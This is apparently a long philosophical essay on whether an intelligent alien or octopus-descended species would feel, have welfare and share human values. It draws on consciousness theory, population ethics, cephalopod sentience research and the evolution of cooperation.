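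Mogensen discusses an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that supports this claim. Suppose we discover a planet of robots and learn, from our best theory of consciousness, that they have no experiences. They nevertheless make art, form friendships and raise families. A scientist catches a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it is obvious that the scientist should stop. His explanation is that the robots have agency, meaning that they have preferences about themselves that guide what they do.

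Mogensen shares the reaction but rejects the explanation, because companies also seem to have preferences that guide what they do, yet we don't grieve when a court breaks one up. He thinks we respond instead to the robots' emotions, the child's protests and the mother's despair, none of which companies have.

This helps the robots only if emotions can occur without consciousness. Mogensen cites experiments in which the psychologists Berridge and Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. Critics suspect that the participants had faint conscious feelings they failed to notice. Even if the reactions were unconscious, Mogensen accepts that they may have been too weak to affect anyone's welfare noticeably, and nobody has induced terror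 or grief in this way.

The robot example has its own weakness: we have to imagine a desperate mother while remembering that she feels nothing, and most of us probably can't keep that up. For this reason, Mogensen doesn't rely much on the example. He has modest credence that unconscious beings with emotions have a welfare, and is much more confident that fulfilling a desire is good for someone only if the desire involves something like a positive emotion.

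François Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that consciousness is probably not especially important for ethics. He assumes that the mind consists only of ordinary physical processes, and infers that consciousness either doesn't exist or is very different from how it seems from the inside. If it doesn't exist, moral status can't depend on it. He also gives two reasons to think that, even if it does exist, it can't matter so much morally.

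One reason is *indeterminacy*. Suppose that human consciousness is a particular way of broadcasting information across the brain. An octopus's brain would presumably do something only partly similar. Kammerer argues that in such cases there may be no fact about whether the similarity is great enough for the animal to count as conscious, so we would have to decide how to use the word "conscious". He finds it unsatisfactory for a creature's moral status to depend on an arbitrary decision about a word. This problem would probably be worse for aliens who share no ancestors with us than for any animal on Earth.

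The other reason concerns our justification for believing that pain is bad. We are sure of it because the badness seems obvious when we attend to our own pain. But if looking inward misleads us about what pain is, we should trust it less about how bad pain is. Kammerer concludes that we have lost our usual grounds for treating conscious suffering as uniquely important, though not that pain is harmless. He suggests building ethics on desires instead, because things start to matter to a creature when it wants them. We can define desires by what they do, so he thinks there will be a fact about which creatures have them.

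The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended the importance of consciousness against both arguments, and Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, maintains his own position. Desires may not be a much safer basis for moral concern. Kammerer accepts that they range from whatever bacteria might have to what a person cares about most deeply, and we still have to decide how much each kind counts. Our own desires may also seem important largely because we feel them, in which case doubts about introspection apply to them too. A philosopher who doesn't think consciousness is physical can reject the whole argument at its first step.

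The case that welfare requires consciousness starts from the judgement that we should save a conscious human over a zombie that behaves identically. Chalmers tentatively suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, so desires, knowledge and friendship are good only for someone who is conscious. Smithies objected that the version of this idea in *Reality+* assumes that welfare requires consciousness without explaining why. His own explanation is that reasons for action come from pleasure and displeasure, which zombies can't feel. This explains why zombies have no welfare, but it also implies that Vulcans, who are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, have none.

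Chalmers doesn't rule out that zombies matter. He would kill a chicken rather than a planet of zombies, because if each zombie has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering as much as a chicken, a thousand zombies matter as much, in expectation, as one chicken. At those odds, a trillion unconscious aliens would matter as much, in expectation, as a billion chickens. But the same calculation applies to anything whose moral status is even slightly uncertain, including trees and companies, so the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

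### From welfare to the value of a future

Even if we count the aliens' welfare exactly as we count ours, we still don't know whether their future is good, because ethicists disagree about whether creating new lives makes the world better. Imagine that humans are gone and an octopus civilisation will contain a billion happy lives, each with a welfare of 10, and ten million lives of agony, each with a welfare of −100. The lives of agony might belong to animals the octopuses farm.

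On the *total view*, the value of a future is the sum of the welfare in it, whatever species that welfare belongs to. The happy lives add 10 billion and the miserable ones subtract 1 billion, so the octopus future is worth 9 billion more than an empty one. But the total view also implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller population of excellent ones, which Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. A large enough population of simple, faintly contented creatures could therefore be better than the best human future.

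On *person-affecting views*, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone. Octopuses who never exist aren't deprived of anything, so a future full of happy octopuses need not be better than an empty one. Most people who hold such views still think it is bad to create a life of agony. If they count those lives but not the happy ones, the octopus future in the example is worth −1 billion. They could still favour the octopuses at gjm's switch, but only for a reason other than the octopuses' happiness.

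On these views, humans who would be born only in the distant future have no more claim to exist than the octopuses do. If we count only the happiness of new lives, both futures are therefore worth zero, and we can't say what share of a human future's value the octopus future would keep. Aliens who already exist are different, because their lives can go better or worse for them whatever we think about creating new ones.

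*Suffering-focused views* give priority to preventing suffering. On the strictest versions, no amount of happiness makes up for suffering, so the octopus future is again worse than nothing. On milder versions, happiness can make up for suffering, but suffering counts more heavily. In the example, the good and the bad balance when suffering has ten times its ordinary weight. With any greater weight, the octopus future is worse than an empty one, even though about 99 in 100 lives are happy. To judge an alien civilisation in this way, we would need to know how bad its worst lives are and how many there are, and we would learn little from how content its typical citizen is.

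A future may also contain value that isn't good for anyone. Smithies recalls a thought experiment in which the philosopher G. E. Moore compared a world of great natural beauty with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see. Moore thought the beautiful world was better. If he was right, a species without feelings that builds beautiful cities could make the future better than an empty one, even if nobody in it has a life that goes well.

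## Would another intelligent species be able to feel?

An alien that can feel has a welfare on every main theory of welfare, but one that can't feel has a welfare on only some of them, if any. The value of another species' future therefore depends a great deal on whether evolution tends to produce minds that feel. There is no agreed theory of consciousness, so we have to start from what we know about ourselves and other animals.

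### The Copernican argument

Astronomers assume by default that Earth does not occupy a special place in the universe. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, think we should be equally modest about our minds. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Behaviourally sophisticated species have evolved, or will evolve, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe.
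2. Among behaviourally sophisticated species, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness.
3. If some of these species are conscious and others aren't, some important difference between them should go with it.
4. So unless we have specific grounds for doubt, we should assume that a behaviourally sophisticated species is conscious.

A species is *behaviourally sophisticated* if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, as aliens who fly spacecraft would be. This definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the species has any experiences.

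The first premise is modest. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand species means one per billion galaxies, and Schwitzgebel and Pober think there are probably many more species than that. They say the principle would also cover an intelligent species on Earth that humans had never noticed, so presumably it covers the descendants of octopuses too.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If we were conscious and nearly all the other spacefaring species were not, we would be extraordinarily lucky, and nothing would explain our luck. One might object that every species is unique in some way, just as every poker hand is improbable, so our being unusual needs no explanation. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that consciousness is more like a royal flush than a jumble of cards, and does need explaining, because so much seems to depend on it. One might also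 ask why we should compare ourselves with sophisticated species and not, say, with everything that contains carbon. They answer that the principle applies only where we have no evidence that we differ from the comparison group, and we already know we differ from lumps of coal.

A more troubling objection is that our being among the conscious species may need no explanation. Even if only ten of the thousand species are conscious, any being who consciously wonders how it came to be conscious must belong to one of those ten. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest defining an observer by its behaviour, so that the comparison includes the other 990 species, which also build telescopes and discuss their place in the universe. But a reader who thinks that a being without experiences observes nothing can reject this definition, and our own case is then little evidence of how common consciousness is.

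The argument needs the third premise because if, say, one sophisticated species in ten were conscious, it wouldn't take much luck to be one of them. Its proponents think it would be odd if an arbitrary line separated that one species from the other nine. But if we found that an alien species couldn't learn flexibly, or was made of solid wood, we would have a reason to doubt that it was conscious.

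The assumption also doesn't apply to what they call *consciousness mimics*, such as chatbots trained to reproduce human text, because copying explains their resemblance to us. An alien species that evolved without meeting humans can't have copied us.

Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns consciousness in general, so it doesn't show that another species would feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers's Vulcans, for instance, would be conscious but feel neither. One could make the same argument for pleasure and pain, since they are at least as striking as consciousness, but explaining why evolution produces them would make a stronger case.

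### What are feelings for?

A hungry animal that sees food near a predator has to weigh hunger against danger, which have little in common, and it may also be cold, tired or looking for a mate. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) discusses the physiologist Michel Cabanac's proposal that pleasure serves as a common currency in which an animal can weigh such competing needs. Pain is useful too. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* (2022) notes that people who can't feel pain fail to keep track of their injuries and don't live long. Aliens would presumably also have several needs and a body to protect, so natural selection might well give them something like pleasure and pain.

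But a system can weigh its needs in a common currency without feeling anything. A thermostat with two sensors can weigh one reading against the other, and few people think it feels anything. People born without pain also lack the signal that normally produces it, so their injuries show that the signal is useful, but not that the feeling adds anything. Sinmez and colleagues therefore ask whether an artificial system could have each proposed mechanism without any independent sign of experience. If it could, they count the mechanism as evidence of information processing, but not as sufficient evidence of feeling.

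The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025), argues that if natural selection produced sentience, sentience must have had effects that helped animals survive, and scientists should be able to detect those effects today. He suggests looking for animals that seek out sensations for their own sake or try to understand what others feel. His conclusion depends on sentience having been selected for, but it could instead be a by-product. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry that lets it carry oxygen, and the redness needn't have helped any animal survive. If feeling is a by-product too, an alien species might solve the same problems with different mechanisms and never feel anything.

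### The octopus as a test

Octopuses are the closest thing we have to a second experiment in the evolution of intelligence. They became intelligent separately from us, and they are much more distantly related to us than birds or fish are. Their last common ancestor with humans lived over 560 million years ago, according to *Cephalopod Cognition and Sentience* (2025), a guide from the London School of Economics (LSE).

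In 2021 a team at LSE led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch published a *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, which covered octopuses and their relatives along with crabs, lobsters and shrimps. It used eight criteria. The first four concern the nervous system:

- The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli.
- Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses.
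- Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
- Painkillers, or similar substances the body makes, change how the animal responds to harm.

The other four concern behaviour:

- The animal weighs the risk of harm against a reward.
- It protects an injury in a way that depends on where the injury is.
- It learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple conditioning.
- When injured, it shows that it values a painkiller.

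No single criterion proves sentience. Birch's team had high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven of the eight criteria, and called the evidence for their sentience very strong. The British government extended its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to octopuses partly because of the team's review.

Schnell, Browning, Birch and colleagues published an update, *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (2026). They now have high or very high confidence that octopuses and cuttlefish meet six of the criteria, that squid meet five, and that nautiluses, the relatives that kept their outer shells, meet one. The remaining criteria lacked good evidence, and the team was not confident that any animal had failed one. For example, they found no properly controlled study of whether any cephalopod weighs harm against reward.

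The biologist Robyn Crook published the best-known experiment in 2021. She injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of some octopuses and harmless saline into others. The octopuses that received acid groomed the injection site with their beaks, removing some of the skin. They also learned to avoid the chamber they associated with the injection. Crook then numbed the injected arm with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. The octopuses that had received acid came to prefer the chamber where this happened, but those that had received saline did not. In separate preparations without the central brain, she recorded activity in the nerve tract that links the arms to the brain. This activity lasted more than 30 minutes after an acid injection, and lidocaine quickly stopped it.

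The learned avoidance is stronger evidence of feeling than the immediate reaction. Schnell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which even severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches and acid, though not from a gentle touch. A severed arm can react by reflex, but it can't remember which room to avoid. Something about the injection must have mattered enough to the octopus to change where it later chose to go.

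The preference for lidocaine is harder to interpret. As Sinmez and colleagues report, Schnell's team pointed out that the experiment lacked a group that received acid and then saline instead of lidocaine. Without that group, we can't be sure the octopuses preferred the second chamber because it had brought them relief.

Other evidence makes a simple reflex less likely. In one study that Schnell and colleagues describe, octopuses with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of the five had wrapped neighbouring arms around it. Uninjured octopuses did neither. Injured squid become more easily startled all over their bodies but don't tend the wound, even when they can reach it.

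*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) describes blinded octopuses that learned by touch to push away an object after electric shocks. When researchers removed the upper part of the brain, the octopuses kept accepting the object despite the shocks. This shows that the learning depends on the brain. The octopuses may have stopped feeling the shocks, but they may equally have felt them and been unable to remember what caused them.

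If octopuses feel pain, feeling may have evolved more than once. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) attributes sentience to all vertebrates, to octopuses and to arthropods such as insects and crabs, but not to amphioxus, a small fish-like animal with a very simple brain. Amphioxus is more closely related to us than octopuses are. So if this classification is right, either sentience arose separately in our lineage and that of octopuses, or the ancestors of amphioxus lost it. Separate origins would be good evidence that sentience evolves easily.

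Even if feeling evolved separately several times, each origin would still be among animals on Earth. Humans and octopuses inherited neurons and, by Sinmez and colleagues' count, at least 30 families of signalling molecules from the same ancestor. *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris* (2026) describes the ability to detect harmful stimuli as a feature that nearly all animals share. An alien would have none of this inheritance. The octopus experiments are therefore much better evidence about octopuses' own descendants, who would start with whatever feelings octopuses have now, than about life elsewhere.

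Some critics think humanlike consciousness may require our biology. In their 2026 draft *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel reply that aliens could have experiences very different from ours. They argue that the universe contains at least a thousand sophisticated species, that these species are made of substantially different materials, and that some of the differently made ones are conscious. But they defend the last step with their Copernican principle, so the argument won't persuade anyone who already rejects that principle.

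### Soares's case for doubt

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2022 that human-style consciousness may be an accident of our evolutionary history. He gave odds of 1:2 or 1:3 (a probability of 33% or 25%) that many advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few. These odds assume that he isn't hugely mistaken about how minds work, and he put the chance that he is at about one in four. He didn't know what odds to give in that case, so his overall probability could be between about 19% and 50%.

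To show that achieving goals is different from having experiences, Soares imagines a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions. If the future that follows isn't full of paperclips, the machine resets time and tries another random sequence. In the history that survives, the machine seems to have planned brilliantly. It has built factories, spread through space and defended itself against everyone who tried to stop it. But it never planned, learned or thought, and there is no reason to suppose that it felt anything either.

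The example shows that an outcome can look like the work of a mind when no mind produced it. We can learn much less from it about aliens, because no living thing can restart the universe whenever it makes a mistake. An evolved species has to learn from a few attempts, remember what hurt it and choose between needs with a limited brain, and feelings may be useful for exactly these tasks. Natural selection is a more realistic example of a process that produces intricate things without experiencing anything, but it takes millions of years and can't plan a journey to another star.

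Soares has a better argument against inferring feelings from behaviour. Suppose that what matters morally is silently saying "I sneezed" to yourself after you sneeze, and that all humans do this. Seeing a dog sneeze wouldn't show that the dog does it too, because the sneeze and the silent comment have different causes, and dogs might have only the cause of the sneeze. Similarly, an alien might recoil from a flame for the same evolutionary reasons we do, but lack whatever further process makes the burn hurt. Soares adds that people are far too quick to see minds, even in stick figures, so our strong sense that a creature is suffering is weak evidence when the creature isn't built like us.

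This argument also applies to the octopus. Meeting the LSE criteria would be good evidence of feeling if feeling is part of how an animal evaluates harm and learns from it. If feeling is a further step that happens to follow in humans, an octopus could meet all eight criteria and feel nothing. More experiments on avoidance and grooming won't settle which view is right, because the results are compatible with both. We would need to know which brain processes make humans feel an injury rather than only register it, and then look for those processes in other animals.

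Meeting the aliens might not settle whether they can feel, either. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan imagines that explorers find a featureless white cube on the Moon and engineers discover an alien agent inside it. If the engineers arrange for people to interact with the agent, we can begin to understand what it is trying to do. Shanahan says this would put us in the position we are already in with octopuses, and wouldn't by itself tell us whether the agent is conscious.

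Soares doesn't set out the theory of consciousness behind his odds, which makes them hard to check. He hints that our consciousness involves a kind of shortcut in how the brain represents itself, and that this shortcut may be rare among aliens. If he is right, it is strange to be confident that octopuses feel. Intelligent aliens might be better candidates than octopuses, because a species that builds a civilisation probably has to keep track of its members' promises, plans and mistakes. Its members would find it useful to represent their own minds as well as one another's, but they might do so without our shortcut.

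An intelligent species produced by natural selection seems more likely than not to be sentient. The case is strongest for the descendants of octopuses. For aliens, it depends on the Copernican argument and on a plausible but unproven explanation of what feelings are for, so a probability as high as 90% would be hard to defend.

### Would their lives be good?

A species that can feel could still experience more suffering than pleasure. The octopus evidence is little help in judging that balance, because most of the experiments test for signs of pain. They could make us fairly confident that octopuses suffer but leave us unsure how much pleasure they feel.

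In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that evolution probably produces more total suffering than enjoyment in nature. Most animals have far more young than can survive to breed, so failures greatly outnumber successes. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering exist to motivate animals, that both use up some of the body's resources, and that each increase in a feeling's intensity uses more resources than the last.

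In *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng reported an error in the original model. The corrected model no longer implied that suffering predominates, but it didn't imply that enjoyment does either.

A simplified example shows why the result can go either way. Suppose that nine animals fail for every one that succeeds, and that the gap between how good success feels and how bad failure feels motivates them. Because suffering is nine times as common as enjoyment, the body uses the fewest resources to create that gap by making the rare successes intense and the common failures milder. How much milder depends on how quickly the resources a feeling requires increase with its intensity.

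| The cost of a feeling grows with | One success feels this many times as intense as one failure | Total enjoyment compared with total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity to the power of 1.5 | 81 | 9 to 1 |
| The square of intensity | 9 | 1 to 1 |
| The cube of intensity | 3 | 1 to 3 |

In all three rows, feelings take steadily more of an animal's resources as they become more intense, as Ng assumed, but suffering predominates only in the last row. Nobody knows which row best describes any real animal. Groff and Ng found, in examples with parameters they thought plausible, that the balance may lean more towards suffering in species with more intense experiences. That would be bad news if intelligence makes feelings more intense, but it is far from clear that it does.

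Both versions of the model describe animals whose young mostly die and whose feelings were set by natural selection. A species able to settle the galaxy could change both of these conditions. Medicine could keep nearly all of its young alive, as it does for humans in rich countries, and the species could alter its own capacity for pain with drugs or gene editing. Jo Cameron, who feels no pain, shows how far one person can differ from what is normal for humans. Pain protects the body, but a civilisation with good enough technology could perhaps replace it with a warning that doesn't hurt.

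It is less certain that the species would do this. It might think that pain builds character, or its rulers might find that anxious workers are more productive than contented ones. Groups that eliminated their distress could also lose out to rivals that kept it. Once a species can choose its feelings, the balance of suffering and enjoyment depends mainly on what it values and who makes the choice.

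## Would evolution give another species values like ours?

A species able to redesign its own feelings would start from the motives natural selection gave its ancestors. Davis expects those motives to overlap with ours. Soares thinks they could plausibly overlap a great deal or hardly at all. To judge between these possibilities, we need to know how selection produces motives and how many different motives could have served the same function.

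### From fitness to motives

An animal's *fitness* is, roughly, its success in passing on its genes. Selection favours whatever raises fitness, but animals don't aim at fitness. A reed warbler feeds any chick that gapes at it from its nest. Warblers that did this left more descendants than those that didn't, because the chick was nearly always their own. When a cuckoo lays an egg in the nest, the warbler feeds the cuckoo's chick.

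Human motives are similar. The children of siblings are more likely to die young or have serious illnesses, and people avoid sex with their siblings even in societies that know nothing about heredity. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson (1986) explain that children who live closely together before the age of about six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later. This also happened to unrelated children who grew up together in Israeli kibbutzim, and to Chinese couples whose families had raised them together so that they could marry. Selection gave us an aversion to sex with the people we grew up with, who are usually our siblings, rather than to inbreeding as such.

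Motives can also outlast the conditions that made them useful. Ruse and Wilson point out that people easily develop phobias of snakes, spiders and heights, but very rarely of cars, guns or electric sockets, which are now more dangerous to most of us.

This means two species could come to want different things even if they faced the same problems. For example, many motives could have kept siblings from mating, such as a dislike of people who smell like oneself or an urge to leave home before adulthood. Each would have become a goal in its own right. Soares pictures fitness as shattering into separate goals, and he expects those goals to differ between species.

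### Why animals help one another

*Kin selection* is one reason that selection doesn't eliminate helping, even though helping usually puts the helper at a disadvantage. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread even if the helpers themselves have fewer young.

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. Let *C* be what the help costs the helper and *B* what it gives the relative, both measured in surviving offspring. Let *r* be their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that they share a particular gene because they inherited it from the same recent ancestor. Selection favours the help if

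*r* × *B* > *C*

Suppose an act of help leaves the helper with 1 fewer offspring and the recipient with 1.5 more. Human brothers and sisters have a relatedness of 0.5, so the recipient's gain multiplied by relatedness is 0.75. This is less than the helper's loss of 1, so selection works against the help. At a relatedness of 0.75, the product is 1.125, and selection favours the help.

A relatedness of 0.75 does occur between full sisters among ants, bees and wasps. Males of these species hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so a father gives every daughter exactly the same genes. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they got from their father, which make up half their total, and on average half of those they got from their mother. But a female's relatedness to her brother, who has no father, is only 0.25. A detail of how a species determines sex can therefore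 change which relatives natural selection favours caring about.

High relatedness only partly explains insect societies. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, which lowers the average relatedness among workers to about 0.3, and termites have sterile workers although both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. Wilson long supported kin selection but later came to doubt it. According to the Long Now Foundation's account of one of his talks, he traced the most cooperative animal societies to young that stayed at the nest, defended it and helped feed the next generation. Many biologists rejected his criticism of kin selection, but in both explanations the helpers start out as family members.

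Unrelated animals can also gain from helping if the help is returned, which is called *reciprocity*. Suppose that each of two partners loses 1 by helping and gains 1.5 when helped, and that each stops for good if the other fails to help. A cheat gains 1.5 once and then nothing, while an honest partner gains 0.5 every round. If there is always a 0.75 chance of another round, the partnership lasts four rounds on average and the honest partner gains 2 in total, more than the cheat. If the chance is 0.5, it lasts two rounds on average and the honest partner gains only 1, less than the cheat. The condition for honest partners to do better has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the chance of another round in place of relatedness.

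*Partner choice* gives animals another reason to treat each other well. Small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer to eat the larger fish's protective mucus. A larger fish that can visit several cleaners swims away from one that bites. Cleaners also tend to serve these visitors before the fish that live nearby and have nowhere else to go. Similarly, a hunter who keeps most of every catch will soon lose his companions if they can join someone more generous. Partner choice therefore favours fairness mainly towards partners who can leave.

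None of these mechanisms determines what the helper feels. In *Evolutionary Ethics* (1986), Ruse describes three ways a species could achieve the same cooperation. Its members could help by rigid instinct, as ants do. They could have "superbrains" that calculate each time whether helping is in their interest. Or they could have moral feelings, as we do. Ruse thinks instinct was too inflexible for an animal that invests as much in each child as we do, and that calculation would have taken a lot of resources and time. By the time you had worked out whether to save a child from a speeding bus, it would be too late. But he also says it was not inevitable that our ancestors would acquire moral feelings.

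A civilisation might have contracts, courts and laws against theft, and keep its promises about as well as we do, even if its citizens valued fairness only instrumentally and would drop it as soon as it stopped serving their other goals. So although any civilisation needs cooperation, this doesn't show that it would share our terminal values.

### Bees and termites with consciences

Charles Darwin expected any social animal that became as intelligent as humans to acquire a sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily ours. In *The Descent of Man* (Darwin, 1871), he compared this to the sense of beauty, which leads different animals to admire very different things. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of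 interfering. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked him for making the brutality of bees moral. But Darwin was describing what such creatures would believe and didn't say they would be right.

Wilson (1979) invented a moral code for termites in his lecture *Comparative Social Theory*. His termites weigh ten kilograms, write in scent and have universities. Their scholars consider certain principles self-evident, including the love of darkness, the sanctity of the caste system, the wickedness of workers who reproduce and the evil of personal rights. The termites love their fertile siblings deeply until those siblings mate, and then hate them. The sick and injured gladly let the others eat them. Wilson argues that human morality is only a tiny part of the range of possible moralities, and that we don't notice this because we have studied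 only one species.

In 1985 Michael Ruse published an essay titled *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* The view he defended with Wilson the following year implies that the answer depends on how the Andromedans evolved. Ruse and Wilson argue that moral beliefs come from inherited biases in how a mind develops, that these biases are products of a species' particular history, and that no moral principles exist apart from them. They think we can easily conceive of intelligent aliens who consider cannibalism, incest or killing one's parents highly moral.

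The examples include both tastes and ways of treating others. A love of darkness or decay may disgust us, but it need not make anyone's life worse, as killing one's parents usually does. If aliens differed from us only in what they found delicious or beautiful, their future might lose very little value by a cosmopolitan standard. Darwin's bees are more troubling because the brothers they kill presumably want to live.

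Wilson's termites also share more with us than he emphasises. They trade, make art, pursue knowledge and argue about whether their ethics comes from their genes. Wilson invented these traits, so they are no evidence that real aliens would have them. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, observes that imaginary aliens reflect their inventors' philosophy. He argues that they are mostly useless for moral arguments unless they could exist in a universe with our physical laws. Hives and termite mounds exist, but nobody knows whether a species living in one could develop science while keeping its rigid castes.

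Wilson raised the possibility that only one evolutionary route leads to civilisation, though he very much doubted it. That route might require communication mainly by sight and sound, a body large enough to carry ten billion neurons, and a social life more like that of mammals than of insects. If so, all civilisations would be at least roughly like ours, and we might discover a truly universal ethics by studying them.

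The historian of science Robert Richards agrees in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019) that our morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that aliens could not have a radically different moral system. One could defend this by saying that a system must involve concern for others to count as moral. On that definition, Darwin's bees would have a mistaken morality or none, but they could still control a future.

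Ruse and Wilson's position also seems too strong, for the opposite reason. They think our sense of fairness grew out of reciprocity, but reciprocity should benefit species on other planets too. If so, part of our morality comes from a problem that many species face, even if the rest comes from being descended from apes.

### What might octopuses come to value?

Octopuses are a hard test for the idea that intelligence leads to human values. Most live alone and survive for only a year or two. In many species, the mother guards her eggs without eating and dies around the time they hatch, and the young drift away among the plankton.

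In these conditions, kin selection and reciprocity have little opportunity to favour helping others. Two hatchlings with the same parents have a relatedness of 0.5, like human siblings, but they will probably never meet again, and nothing suggests they would recognise each other if they did. Two adults that meet on a reef are unlikely to form a long partnership. Selection has instead favoured an animal that finds its own food, explores, hides and avoids larger octopuses, which may eat it.

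Present-day octopuses couldn't build a civilisation, though. An octopus's young never watch it, so nearly everything it has learned dies with it. Wilson thought life in the sea was another obstacle. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson’s New Take on Human Nature*, he says that no octopus, however brilliant, could invent a bellows and forge, and he lists a large body and grasping hands among the other requirements. The descendants we are imagining would have had to find a way around the lack of fire, and they would almost certainly live longer and learn from one another. Those changes would also make cooperation beneficial.

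The values octopuses evolved might depend on how they became social. If mothers began to survive after their eggs hatched and the young stayed near them, families could form, and something like parental love and loyalty between siblings could evolve. But octopuses could become social as adults, without families. Divers off eastern Australia have found octopuses living in dens close together, signaling to one another, fighting and mating. If strangers kept gathering around scarce dens for millions of years, reciprocity and partner choice could give their descendants a strong respect for property and bargains, but no particular love of children.

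The number of young a species produces could also affect its values. Suppose that a female lays 100,000 eggs and the population stays the same size. On average, only two of her young, or one in 50,000, will live to breed. A mother who grieved for each dead hatchling would have no time for anything else. If the species kept reproducing this way, its members might think about dead hatchlings roughly as we think about acorns that never become oaks, even if the hatchlings could suffer.

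This is speculation, but it shows that we could learn more about a civilisation's values from how its ancestors became social than from knowing they were octopuses. It also suggests that creatures who build a civilisation would be more like us than a typical intelligent animal is, because they have to solve more of the problems our ancestors solved.

### Would evolution repeat itself?

Biologists have long disagreed about how closely evolution would follow the same course if it started again. *Convergence* means that different lineages separately evolve similar traits. *Contingency* means that an outcome depends on accidents that could easily have gone another way.

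The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly converges on the same small set of workable solutions, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. Among his many examples are octopuses and vertebrates, which both have camera-like eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eyes.

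Some scientists apply similar reasoning to aliens' behaviour. A forum post, *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues that working out what aliens value needn't be harder than modelling how they would spread through space. It cites two works as signs of progress. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection must operate wherever complex life exists, so aliens will face many of the same problems as animals on Earth, such as how to move, communicate and live in groups. Todd and Miller (2017) suggest that intelligent species anywhere will have had to search for resources, avoid dangers such as disease, and send signals to mates and rivals. They expect these tasks to have left traces in how aliens think. The post acknowledges that this research isn't mainly about moral values.

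The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case for contingency in *Wonderful Life* (1989). He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 500 million years old, and playing it again. Many lineages alive then soon died out, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed. With slightly different luck, the small group that led to vertebrates might have disappeared, and nothing like humans would have evolved.

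In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell sides with Gould on much of this. Many cases of convergence occur in lineages that inherited the same developmental machinery, so they don't show what would happen on a planet where life began separately. But Powell is more optimistic that minds of some sort would recur, because complex brains and active, flexible behaviour evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and octopuses. He is more doubtful about human-like cumulative culture.

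We can leave aside how rare civilisations are, though, because we are supposing that another species has already built one and asking what it would value. Even if Gould is right that nothing like us would evolve again on a replayed Earth, the few species that built civilisations elsewhere might still all care for their young.

Two species can also evolve traits that do the same thing but work differently. Octopus eyes and ours both form an image, but the octopus's nerve fibres leave from behind the retina, while ours run across the front and leave through a gap, which gives us a blind spot. An image is all an animal needs to see its prey, whereas with values we care about the inner workings. Ruse's ants, calculators and moralists might all protect their partners, but only the moralists would do so for their partners' sake.

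### Sixty societies, one species

There is good evidence that humans everywhere approve of cooperation. The anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that seven kinds of behaviour will count as good wherever they occur:

- helping family
- helping one's group
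- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- respecting superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

The researchers chose 60 societies from around the world, with at least 1,200 pages of reliable description for each, and searched those descriptions for passages about morality. They found 3,460 paragraphs, which yielded 962 judgements about the seven behaviours. In 961 of them, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk, who live on islands in the Pacific and, according to one account, admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of others' power. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property.

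The result is a little less impressive than 961 out of 962 sounds. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours, and fairness turned up in the fewest societies. Coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. Before they discussed their differences, the coders agreed about fairness only slightly more often than they would have by chance, mainly because one of them had counted every kind of sharing as fairness. Still, if some societies regularly condemned helping relatives or returning favours, the study should have found signs of it.

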